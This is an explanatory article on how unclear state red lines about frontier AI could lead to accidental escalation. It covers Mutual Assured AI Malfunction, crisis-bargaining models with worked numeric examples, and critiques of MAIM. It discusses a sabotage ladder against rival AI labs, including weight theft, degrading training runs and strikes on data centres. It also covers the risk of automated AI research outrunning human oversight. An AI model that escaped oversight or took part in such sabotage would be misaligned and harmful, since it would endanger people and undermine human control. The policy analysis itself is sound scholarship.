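# Unclear red lines and accidental escalation in frontier AI development

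## What red lines are and how one can be crossed by accident

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one state sets on another's conduct and backs with an explicit or implied threat to punish or stop a breach. Security analysts now apply the idea to frontier AI, the most capable current AI systems. A government that fears a rival's AI programme might sabotage it, or even bomb it, once the work passes a certain point. Most of the writing focuses on the United States and China, since they lead the field. Neither has said publicly where its red line is, and each may be unsure of its own.

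A red line is a tool of deterrence, the practice of persuading someone not to act by making them expect to be worse off if they do. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries, yet its nuclear weapons deter them from invading. An everyday red line is a landlord's warning that one more missed payment means eviction. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or duties begin, as set by a developer, a law or an official evaluator, much as a lorry above a certain weight requires a special licence. Escalation is the step-by-step worsening of a conflict, as when a border patrol goes from shouting to firing warning shots and then calls in artillery.

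The advancing state is the one whose AI development approaches a rival's red line. The rival, called the responding state, has to decide whether to tolerate that development or act against it. Its tolerance is the highest level of development it would accept without acting. This can differ from its red line, since a government may announce a line it would never enforce or hold a firm limit it has never mentioned. An accidental crossing happens when the advancing state passes the line without knowing or intending it.

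### Three meanings of "red line"

People debating AI use "red line" for a state's threat against a rival, a company's promise about its own products, and a norm that everyone should observe. Of the three, the state's threat is the kind that can start a war. A company, by contrast, might promise to add protections before releasing any model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company may well expect its models to reach that level, and when they do, it only has to do more security work.

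Breaking a norm may carry no penalty. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls human control of nuclear launches a red line and doubts that every nuclear power would keep to it. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the launch decision. Some norms are not written down. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from their talks included this agreement.

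The different meanings of "red line" are easy to confuse. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes red lines as thresholds that trigger large responses from developers or governments. A developer would respond by restraining its own work, while a government might attack someone else's. A company that announces it has reached its own threshold could therefore alarm a foreign intelligence service that thinks the company has crossed a government's red line.

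### Why a state might act against a rival's AI

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller describes the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could prompt a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. AGI roughly means AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Its advocates have said it could give the state that owns it four advantages: offensive military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate other countries' politics. A government that believed even part of this might consider a preventive attack. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them.

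Mueller's main point is that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than the truth about it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore treats the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a security risk in itself. Some officials already talk in such terms. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, likened advanced AI to nuclear weapons at a conference in Washington on June 30, 2026, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh (*Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*). His comparison suggests which precedents officials may draw on, though it is far from a threat to attack anyone.

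### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will act on this fear. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

The argument begins with a state that tries to dominate its rivals by racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. If the state succeeds and keeps control of the system, it might be able to find every hidden submarine and missile launcher, or build a missile defence that works, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. If it loses control of the system, everyone's survival is in danger, including the rivals'. Both outcomes are bad for a rival, so it has a reason to stop the project early, before anyone can tell which one is coming.

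Stopping a project is easier than protecting one. At most AI companies, Hendrycks and colleagues write, a spy needs only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to gain access. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to recognise. Defence is slower and more expensive. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.

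If all governments understand this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so they should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that it already describes relations between the AI powers and doesn't need a treaty.

The threatened responses form a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage against a developer's messages, devices and buildings. The next is covert sabotage, which includes stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), degrading a training run, or causing chips to fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come after that, followed by physical strikes on the same targets and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably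 unnecessary. They also want each side to know the rungs in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" identifies automated AI research as the point of greatest danger, and so as the development that should prompt a rival to escalate. It calls this an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI systems with no people in the loop. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. The overall gain could be far smaller and still matter, since even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Such a process could lead to both of the outcomes that rivals fear, which are one state gaining a lasting lead and humans losing control of AI. The paper considers loss of control likely if the process runs at full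 speed, because it could outrun human oversight.

It is unclear where a recursion begins. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research, but assistance can grow gradually until little human work remains. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* saw an inherent trade-off, in which a more concrete red line corresponds less closely to the abstract danger that people are worried about.

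The ladder does not solve this problem, because it describes what a responding state might do but gives much less detail about what would make it start. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the trigger in looser terms, such as a "destabilizing" project, or one that any rival believes poses an unacceptable risk. It lists defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems of deterrence, which have no clean technical solution. Whether MAIM can work without precise lines is disputed.

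### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

The main doubt about MAIM concerns its premise. In another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very large lead in AI would probably not overcome nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so a weak state that can still strike back after an attack is safe from conquest. AI would change this only if it made possible a first strike that destroys all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

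Fearon expects neither a successful disarming strike nor a perfect missile shield. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, and Fearon does not see how even a very intelligent machine could reliably estimate the chance of success. The other side could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered another way, such as by smuggling.

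A second reason to doubt that being first would secure dominance is that dominance may depend on the size of the lead, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). If AI advances through a series of levels, a state at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A wide lead would be hard to keep as long as well-resourced spies can steal the leader's model.

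If these writers are right, a well-informed responding state should tolerate a great deal. But Fearon's argument is about conquest and coercion by states. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument does not refute the loss-of-control half of the MAIM premise. A government can also act on a mistaken fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

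It is hard to judge how likely an attack is. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach superintelligence first and then copy them. China's tolerance could therefore be very high, and outsiders have no good way to check.

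### No government has published a line

As of December 2026, no government is known to have published a level of AI development at which it would attack a rival's programme. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in US policy and recommends a short public statement of posture, but the aim is to deter theft and sabotage of American systems, not a rival's progress. A task force that President Trump set up in the autumn of 2026 has yet to deliver its recommendations, which will reportedly cover how Washington should respond to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

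*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also discusses cyber sabotage and, as the final and most dangerous option, missiles and bombs (quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, stressed how close the report was to official Washington and warned that its ideas might become policy. When a government has not stated its red lines, a rival may take an analyst's proposal as a hint of where they are.

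### Four routes to accidental escalation

The most obvious way to cross a red line by accident is to cross one that nobody announced. Suppose China's leaders have privately decided that they will not tolerate an American lab handing its whole research process to AI. A company in California does so to save money, and officials in Washington learn of it months later. China's leaders see a bid for dominance in what the company considered an engineering decision. Formal models of crisis bargaining treat this kind of hidden tolerance as private information. In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI in which states must guess at one another's capabilities and intentions.

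The second route to an accidental crossing is for progress to overshoot a limit that everyone knows, so publishing the line would not help. Suppose both governments understand that the line is AI research without human direction, and a lab means to stop just short of it. The lab trains a model that it expects to need supervision, then discovers that the model does not. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, so such a surprise is quite plausible. Faster research also leaves less time for correction, since a lab that reviews its position once a month would make ten months of progress at the old pace between reviews if research ran ten times faster.

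In the third case, the advancing state stays within the limit but its rival believes it has crossed it. For example, a company might build a huge, closely guarded data centre to serve chatbot customers, and foreign analysts might conclude from the power lines and secrecy that it houses an automated research project. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of attacks on data centres that only run consumer services, and propose inspections to reduce it. The advancing state can also misjudge its rival. Training runs sometimes fail without sabotage, so a developer might blame a foreign power for its own software bug, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never took place. The US-China channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, could help with such misreadings, though according to War on the Rocks it has no verification or enforcement.

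Finally, the line may have moved while the lab kept to its schedule. Chinese leaders might dismiss a training run one year but find it intolerable the next, during a crisis over Taiwan. A line can also move when the meaning of a word changes. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". VOA now uses the term "SI" and explains that it is commonly known as AI. Under that usage, a warning against "superintelligence" drafted in 2025 could cover an ordinary chatbot.

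## What crisis-bargaining models predict when a threshold is unclear

Political scientists study confrontations like these with crisis-bargaining models, mathematical games in which two states want the same thing and either can fight for it. The models treat each state as a single, perfectly rational decision-maker. Real governments are not like that, but the simplification is useful because if even two such states could end up in conflict over an unclear line, wiser leaders would not be enough to prevent it.

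### Why a costly fight should leave room for a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the basic puzzle of why states go to war. Fighting is expensive, so two states that know how a war would probably end should both prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting.

Suppose two players must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. The fight is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, such as $50 each or $65 and $35. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB. The range is never empty because war always costs something.

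In a dispute over AI, the prize might be influence over the world that AI creates. A deal could cap the advancing state's computing power, or let it continue in return for giving its rival access to the results. Fearon thinks few prizes are indivisible, since states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Some people would object that superintelligence can't be shared, because whoever builds it first takes everything. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if only one side can have the prize, both would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war, because a lottery doesn't destroy anything. But the loser of the draw would probably refuse to hand over the prize.

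Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. They may hide what they know to bargain better, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Unclear red lines are mainly a case of hidden knowledge.

### A worked example with a hidden tolerance

The following illustration uses invented numbers. It is a simple case of a game in the appendix to Fearon's article.

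The advancing state chooses a level of AI development, x, between 0 and 1. If its rival tolerates that level, the advancing state gains x and the rival loses x. The rival can also respond, perhaps with sabotage. A response always cancels the gain, and it leaves the advancing state with a loss of L and the rival with a loss of t. The rival therefore tolerates development up to t and responds to anything beyond it, so t is its tolerance. Only the rival knows t, and the advancing state thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

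Under these assumptions, the rival tolerates level x with probability 1 − x and responds with probability x. The advancing state's average payoff is x(1 − x) − Lx, which is highest at x = (1 − L)/2. If L is 0.2, the best choice is 0.4, and the chance of a response is 40%.

The advancing state judges the odds correctly and risks a response it doesn't want because, up to the point where it stops, going further is worth more to it than the extra safety of stopping sooner. A harsher penalty makes it only gradually more careful. Tripling L from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the chance of a response from 40% to 20%, and the risk disappears only when L reaches 1 and the state doesn't advance at all.

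The United States and China could each be in this position towards the other. If their tolerances are unrelated, the chance that neither faces a response is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the chance of at least one response is 64%.

Now suppose the advancing state knows t. It goes exactly that far and stops, so the rival never has a reason to respond. Since the average tolerance is 0.5, average development rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

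| | Tolerance hidden | Tolerance known |
|---|---|---|
| Level the advancing state chooses | 0.4 | 0.5 on average |
| Chance of a response | 40% | 0% |
| Advancing state's average payoff | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Responding state's average payoff | −0.32 | −0.5 |
| Both together | −0.16 | 0 |

The responding state's average loss is 0.32. In 60% of cases it tolerates development of 0.4, which contributes 0.24. In the other 40% it responds, losing 0.2 on average, which contributes 0.08. The two states' combined loss from secrecy is 0.16, all of it from conflict. Half is the damage that responses do to the advancing state, and half is what the responding state loses by carrying them out.

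### Why the rival would hide or understate its tolerance

Disclosure is better for the two states together, but the responding state is the one that would have to disclose, and doing so would raise its average loss from 0.32 to 0.5.

A very tolerant rival gains the most from keeping its tolerance secret. If its tolerance is 0.9, secrecy limits its loss to 0.4, because the advancing state stops there in case the rival is stricter. If the advancing state knew its tolerance, the rival would lose 0.9. A strict rival has little reason to reveal its tolerance either. If its tolerance is 0.1, it loses 0.1 either way, by responding if its tolerance is secret or from development it tolerates if its tolerance is known. Disclosure would prevent the conflict but leave this rival no better off.

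If the advancing state asked how much its rival would tolerate, every rival would want to name a low figure, so the advancing state would ignore the answer. Fearon proves a general version of this result for announcements that do not themselves change either state's payoffs. Unless the advancing state chooses at random among several demands, it makes the same demand whatever its rival announces, and the risk of war stays the same. A published red line may therefore reveal little about a government's tolerance, however precisely it describes the forbidden conduct.

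Fearon finds this problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it barely changed German leaders' minds, since they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

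Sometimes a state can't prove its strength without weakening itself. Before their war in 1904, Japan understood the military balance much better than Russia did. Fearon points out that Japan could not have convinced the Russians by praising its own army, and that explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government that can sabotage a foreign AI lab has the same problem, because if it shows the lab how it would get in, the lab can fix the vulnerability.

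### Threats that cost something to make

A warning is more believable if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. In a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon distinguished two ways to send such a warning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) summarises the distinction and later adapts it to AI. A state can sink costs by spending something now that it won't get back whatever happens. It can also tie its hands by making itself worse off later if it fails to do what it said. Mobilising an army does some of both, since it costs money immediately and changes what the state can expect from a later war.

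Sinking costs would not help the rival in the worked example. Suppose it could spend money to convince the advancing state that its tolerance is 0.2. A rival whose tolerance really is 0.2 would gain nothing, because it loses 0.2 either way. A bluffer with a tolerance of 0.8 would cut its loss from 0.4 to 0.2. The bluffer would therefore pay more for the signal than the honest rival, so the advancing state could not treat the spending as evidence of a low tolerance.

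Tying hands can work because it changes what the state will do. Suppose the leader of the state with a tolerance of 0.8 promises the public to stop any development above 0.2, and breaking this promise would do political damage worth 0.6. The state would then lose more by tolerating anything above 0.2 than the 0.8 it would lose by responding, so the red line at 0.2 would no longer be a bluff.

The promise also makes accidents more damaging. If a lab overshoots to 0.3 by mistake, the leader now loses 0.8 by responding, when it would have lost only 0.3 by ignoring the overshoot. Fearon warns more generally that costly signals don't remove the risk of war through miscalculation and may increase it, because the most convincing signals are often those that make war more likely.

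### When the line is public but the measurement is uncertain

In the second version of the example, everyone knows that the rival's tolerance is 0.5, but the rival can only estimate the level of development. The estimate may be too high or too low by as much as s, with every error in that range equally likely. The rival responds whenever the estimate is above 0.5.

The advancing state protects itself by stopping short of the line. Its best safety margin is the smaller of s and (t + L − s)/2. The table gives results for t = 0.5 and L = 0.2.

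| Largest possible error (s) | Where the advancing state stops | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 31% |

When the possible error is small, the advancing state holds back far enough to rule out a false alarm. Once the error passes about 0.23, doing so would mean giving up too much development, so the state accepts some risk. At an error of 0.4, it stops at 0.35, well inside the limit, but still faces a 31% chance of a response. It goes slightly further than it would with an error of 0.3, because each step back reduces the risk by less when the error is larger.

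A vague line affects the advancing state the same way an uncertain measurement does. If the rival measures perfectly but the advancing state knows only that the rival's tolerance is between 0.4 and 0.6, the advancing state stops at 0.4 and runs no risk, just as it does when the line is exactly 0.5 and the measurement error is at most 0.1. So an inexact line can still prevent accidental crossings if the remaining uncertainty is small, but measurements of AI ability may not meet that condition.

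The percentages in both versions follow from the invented numbers and aren't estimates for the United States and China. If the advancing state had good reason to think most rivals were very tolerant, for instance, it would choose a different level and face a different risk. The example also leaves out most of what could happen after a response, such as sabotage failing or provoking retaliation.

The model also simplifies how the states behave. The advancing state controls its level of development exactly, whereas a real lab can overshoot. The states interact only once, so neither has a reputation to protect, and they cannot negotiate. In the second version, the rival follows its estimate mechanically. A shrewder rival would realise that the advancing state had stopped at 0.35 and ignore the alarm, but if the advancing state expected that, it would go further. One side's gain is also always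 the other's loss, which leaves out benefits that both might share and the danger that humans lose control of AI.

### Why shifting power can cause conflict even when every line is clear

The models discussed so far attribute conflict to what one side doesn't know. Powell instead asks when two states would fight even if each knew everything about the other. They may do so when power is about to shift sharply from one to the other, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

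Suppose two states are equally strong today and divide some benefit between them every year, but a new AI system will soon raise one state's chance of winning a war to 80%. War would destroy a fifth of the benefit and give the winner the rest. If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of getting 80% of the benefit from then on, which is worth 40% on average. Once the rising state has the system, it could expect 64% of the benefit by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The declining state can then expect at most 36%. If it cares enough about the future, it will attack now, even if the rising state offers it the entire benefit until the system arrives.

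Both states would be better off with a permanent 50–50 split, since war today is worth only 40% to each. They agree on all the facts, and they could write the terms in one sentence. But once the rising state could get 64% by force, it would have no reason to accept 50%, and there is no world government to hold it to the agreement.

Powell's general condition is that states fight when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace would save. In this simple case, if d is the share of the benefit that war destroys and Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, patient states fight when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys one fifth of the benefit, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. Speed also matters, because a slow shift leaves time to adjust the bargain. Automated AI research worries people partly for this reason.

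Fearon argues that a declining state may go to war because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it does not expect that rival to attack. A U.S. promise not to attack would therefore leave much of Beijing's possible concern unaddressed, because the United States could still use a large lead in AI to demand better terms on trade or Taiwan.

Red lines are meant to help with this problem by threatening a fight later if the rising state goes too far. Fearon notes that if the declining state could bind itself to carry out such a threat, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack early. But once its rival is much stronger, fighting may be worse than giving in, and the rival knows this. A red line is more credible if it comes before the main shift in power, when the declining state would still rather enforce it than let the rival cross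 it. A worried government therefore has reason to draw its line early, for example at preparations for automated AI research rather than at superintelligence itself.

#### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

Whether AI progress comes in small steps or large jumps could matter as much as its speed. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. Each concession leads to further demands, but the weakening side never fights as long as small pieces of territory bring only small gains in power. This is because the stronger state always asks for just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between conceding and fighting.

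Conflict becomes possible when one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump in power. In Powell's version, war destroys a share d of the benefits, and fighting is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d). If d is one fifth, the minimum jump is again 25 percentage points.

If AI makes a state stronger a little at a time, a rational rival might tolerate each step and end up far weaker without ever having a good moment to object. Advancing in small steps could then be a safe way to test the rival's limits. If the last step to full automation of AI research brings a sudden jump in power, the rival has a reason to act just before it. It is uncertain whether AI will shift power gradually or suddenly, and the two governments may disagree about which to expect.

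#### When better information brings conflict closer

Powell uses the 1930s to show that learning more about a rival does not always help avoid war. Britain and France made growing concessions to Germany while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that no concession they could accept would satisfy him, and they went to war. Similarly, a government that learned exactly what a rival's AI programme was for might conclude that it had to attack.

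The cost of keeping watch can also lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship. He wondered whether the country had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. Powell infers that Eisenhower expected deterrence to work but worried about its cost. A government that had to spy on every large data centre for decades might reason similarly, though espionage costs far less than a Cold War army.

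#### How far the argument applies to AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the approach of superintelligence and puts more weight on the inability to commit. Powell's condition supports part of that view, but it cannot hold if war would destroy half of the benefit or more, because Δ would then have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of what either side cares about, so this version of the model gives no reason to start one over a shift in power.

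Powell's condition is more useful for explaining why a government would want to stop a rival than for predicting which method it would choose. War in the model settles the dispute permanently, but a lab can repair its computers after covert sabotage and start again. A smaller shift in power therefore may not justify sabotage, even though a government would lose much less by it than by war.

The advantage of striking first can have the same effect as a rise in a rival's power. A government that has found a flaw in a foreign lab's network may lose its way in if it waits, because the lab could discover the flaw. In Powell's terms, waiting shifts power towards the lab. Fearon doubts that such advantages are often large enough to cause a war alone. He thinks they more often narrow the range of possible deals and so make secrets and misunderstandings more dangerous.

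He also describes a possible remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. An AI equivalent might be to give the rival advanced models or chips. That would reduce the coming shift in power, but the advancing state would give up much of its lead.

### When the rival cannot see the build-up

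In Powell's example, power shifts regardless of what the two states do. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large shifts instead result from a government's decision to arm, so the government could avoid them by choosing not to.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails when decisions to arm are perfectly transparent. A state thinking of arming knows that its rival would attack as soon as it saw a threatening build-up, so it doesn't start. An earlier abstract on Monteiro's page *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* concludes that a preventive war over arming requires uncertainty about whether the other side is arming.

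Secrecy removes this protection. A state may hope to finish its build-up before anyone notices, and a rival that knows this may strike without conclusive proof. Suppose another state's hidden AI project would harm a government ten times as much as launching a preventive strike would. The government would have reason to strike once it thought the chance of such a project was above 10%. If its estimates were accurate, up to nine in ten strikes made near that level of suspicion would hit a country with no hidden project.

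These results partly support MAIM, whose threat of sabotage should work best when each side can see what the other is building. They also mean that a perfectly clear line won't prevent conflict if neither side can tell whether the other is respecting it.

It is less certain that AI development counts as a decision to arm. A secret government programme to automate AI research would fit that description well. But private companies mostly build AI for commercial reasons, and to Beijing their progress may look more like economic growth than a military build-up. A threat against Washington can restrain these companies only if Washington is able and willing to stop them. If it isn't, Powell's problem applies again, and even full transparency may not prevent conflict.

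### When a limited conflict escalates by accident

A response to a crossed line could also lead to a much larger war that neither side intended. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models this danger for nuclear-armed states. In its main model, neither side has secrets. The accidental escalation happens after fighting begins, for example through a false warning or an attack on communications that the other side needs for its nuclear forces.

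The defender first decides how strong to make its conventional forces. The challenger then decides whether to make a move, and the defender decides whether to fight or give in. A conflict can end in victory for either side or in a nuclear exchange. Schram assumes that evenly matched opponents fight longer, which leaves more time for an accident.

If the defender would win a conventional war with probability p, the conflict tends to end by ordinary means at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), and in nuclear war at the rate n. The chance that it ends in nuclear war is n divided by the sum of the two rates. If α and n are both 1, for example, that chance is 20% when the sides are equally likely to win and about 8% when one has a 90% chance of winning.

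This danger makes the challenger more reluctant to start a conflict, so the defender may need fewer conventional forces to deter it. But it also makes the defender more reluctant to fight back, so the defender may need more forces to make its threat believable. A responding state that threatens to attack data centres has this second problem. The more likely an attack is to end in nuclear war, the more AI development that state will prefer to tolerate, whatever it has said in public.

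Schram also finds that nuclear-armed states should fight less often but may fight more aggressively when they do, to finish quickly. He suggests this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully. By the same reasoning, a government that had decided to stop a rival's AI project might launch one heavy attack rather than climb the MAIM ladder gradually through months of small acts of sabotage.

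That inference needs caution because Schram leaves to future research the possibility that a larger first attack is more likely to set off a nuclear response. His model also assumes that neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over the prize. That assumption might not hold for a government that saw a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival.

### Whether an advancing state can show restraint

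The advancing state can also try to make its rival less afraid, an option that the other models mostly leave out. Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling". If the reassurance succeeded, the rival would tolerate more American progress before it considered an attack.

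Their model adapts the games of Fearon and Powell. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a costly signal of good intentions, and its rival then decides whether to launch a preventive attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive United States would benefit from doing so, leaving the rival worse off than if it had attacked early.

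A restrained state cannot credibly signal its restraint just by spending money, because an aggressive state gains even more from avoiding an early attack and will match any payment the restrained state would make. The bluffer in the worked example had the same advantage. Spreading the payments over several years does not help if the state has to make them regardless of how it behaves.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, so the rival would no longer need to know which kind of government it faced. The penalty could be damage to the country's reputation or the loss of a refundable deposit. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country that dominated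 the world might not care much what others thought of it.

A rival that fully believes the current president may still prefer to attack, because a later president could be less restrained. If being dominated by the United States would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, the rival would rather attack at once when the chance that a restrained United States later turns aggressive exceeds 10%.

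Patell and Guest propose several measures but expect none to be enough alone. Congress could take more control over decisions to strike first. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

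Each measure has weaknesses. A country with powerful AI might consider the loss of the chips minor, or take them back by force. Other governments would struggle to verify that American AI systems followed their specifications and that no secret systems existed. New rules for AI-designed weapons, though meant to reassure, might cause alarm by suggesting that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept their more drastic proposals today.

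They are more optimistic about a rival that is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that overwhelming superiority is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival gives the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the one before it comes true. The combined chance of being trampled is then 12.5%, which is above the 10% at which it would attack. If American restraint lowered the last chance to one third, the combined chance would fall to about 8%, and the rival would prefer to wait. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a partly believable promise could prevent an attack, and how easily a hostile speech or a change of government could bring the danger back.

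## The case for precise lines

When a state can only guess what its rival will tolerate, it runs some risk of attack even if it chooses carefully. The most direct remedy is for each government to say in advance what it will not accept, in terms both sides can check.

If a red line is precise, the other side knows what to avoid, even when the line is partly a bluff. A company can turn a limit on the size of training runs into a rule its engineers can follow, which it can't do with a ban on "destabilising" projects. Precision also makes bluffing riskier. A leader who publicly promises to stop a rival and then doesn't will lose face only if the public can see that the rival crossed the line. If the leader has forbidden only "destabilising" work, they can always decide that the latest project doesn't qualify.

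There is also a reason to settle the wording early: Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some indication that international crises are most prone to escalate in their early stages. The first moves in a crisis reveal a lot about each side's red lines. Publishing a line in calmer times would provide some of that information before anyone has mobilised troops or broken into a network.

### What a workable line needs

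The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt superintelligence development. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not sit idle while a rival races ahead. Its main objection is that MAIM has no usable red line.

MIRI sets three conditions for a precise line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the state that draws the line must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. MIRI's example of deterrence is Taiwan, where the implicit American line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. That line meets the conditions fairly well, since an invasion fleet is hard to hide and the meaning of "invasion" is clear. It works less well against gradual pressure, in which no single step looks like an attack.

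Hendrycks expects fully automated AI research, his example of a red line, to take months, which would leave time to notice and sabotage it. MIRI thinks it could go much faster. By the time the line is crossed, the lab may be a short step from a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal, so the response would have to be almost immediate. The response would also have to work, but MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delay. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have.

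Gradual progress is a further problem, because a lab can approach full automation without ever taking a step that would justify an attack.

A government would find it hard to draw the line further back, at the abilities that make automated research possible, because those abilities arrive as part of general progress. A model built to be the best available programmer will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training or better software around it. Even they struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign government has to follow all this through spies.

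Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat needs a line that the threatening state can monitor, which it can't do without inspections. The argument is probably less circular than that, since a frightened government may act on suspicion, and its rival may agree to inspections for that reason. But acting on suspicion leads to the false alarms that a precise line is supposed to prevent.

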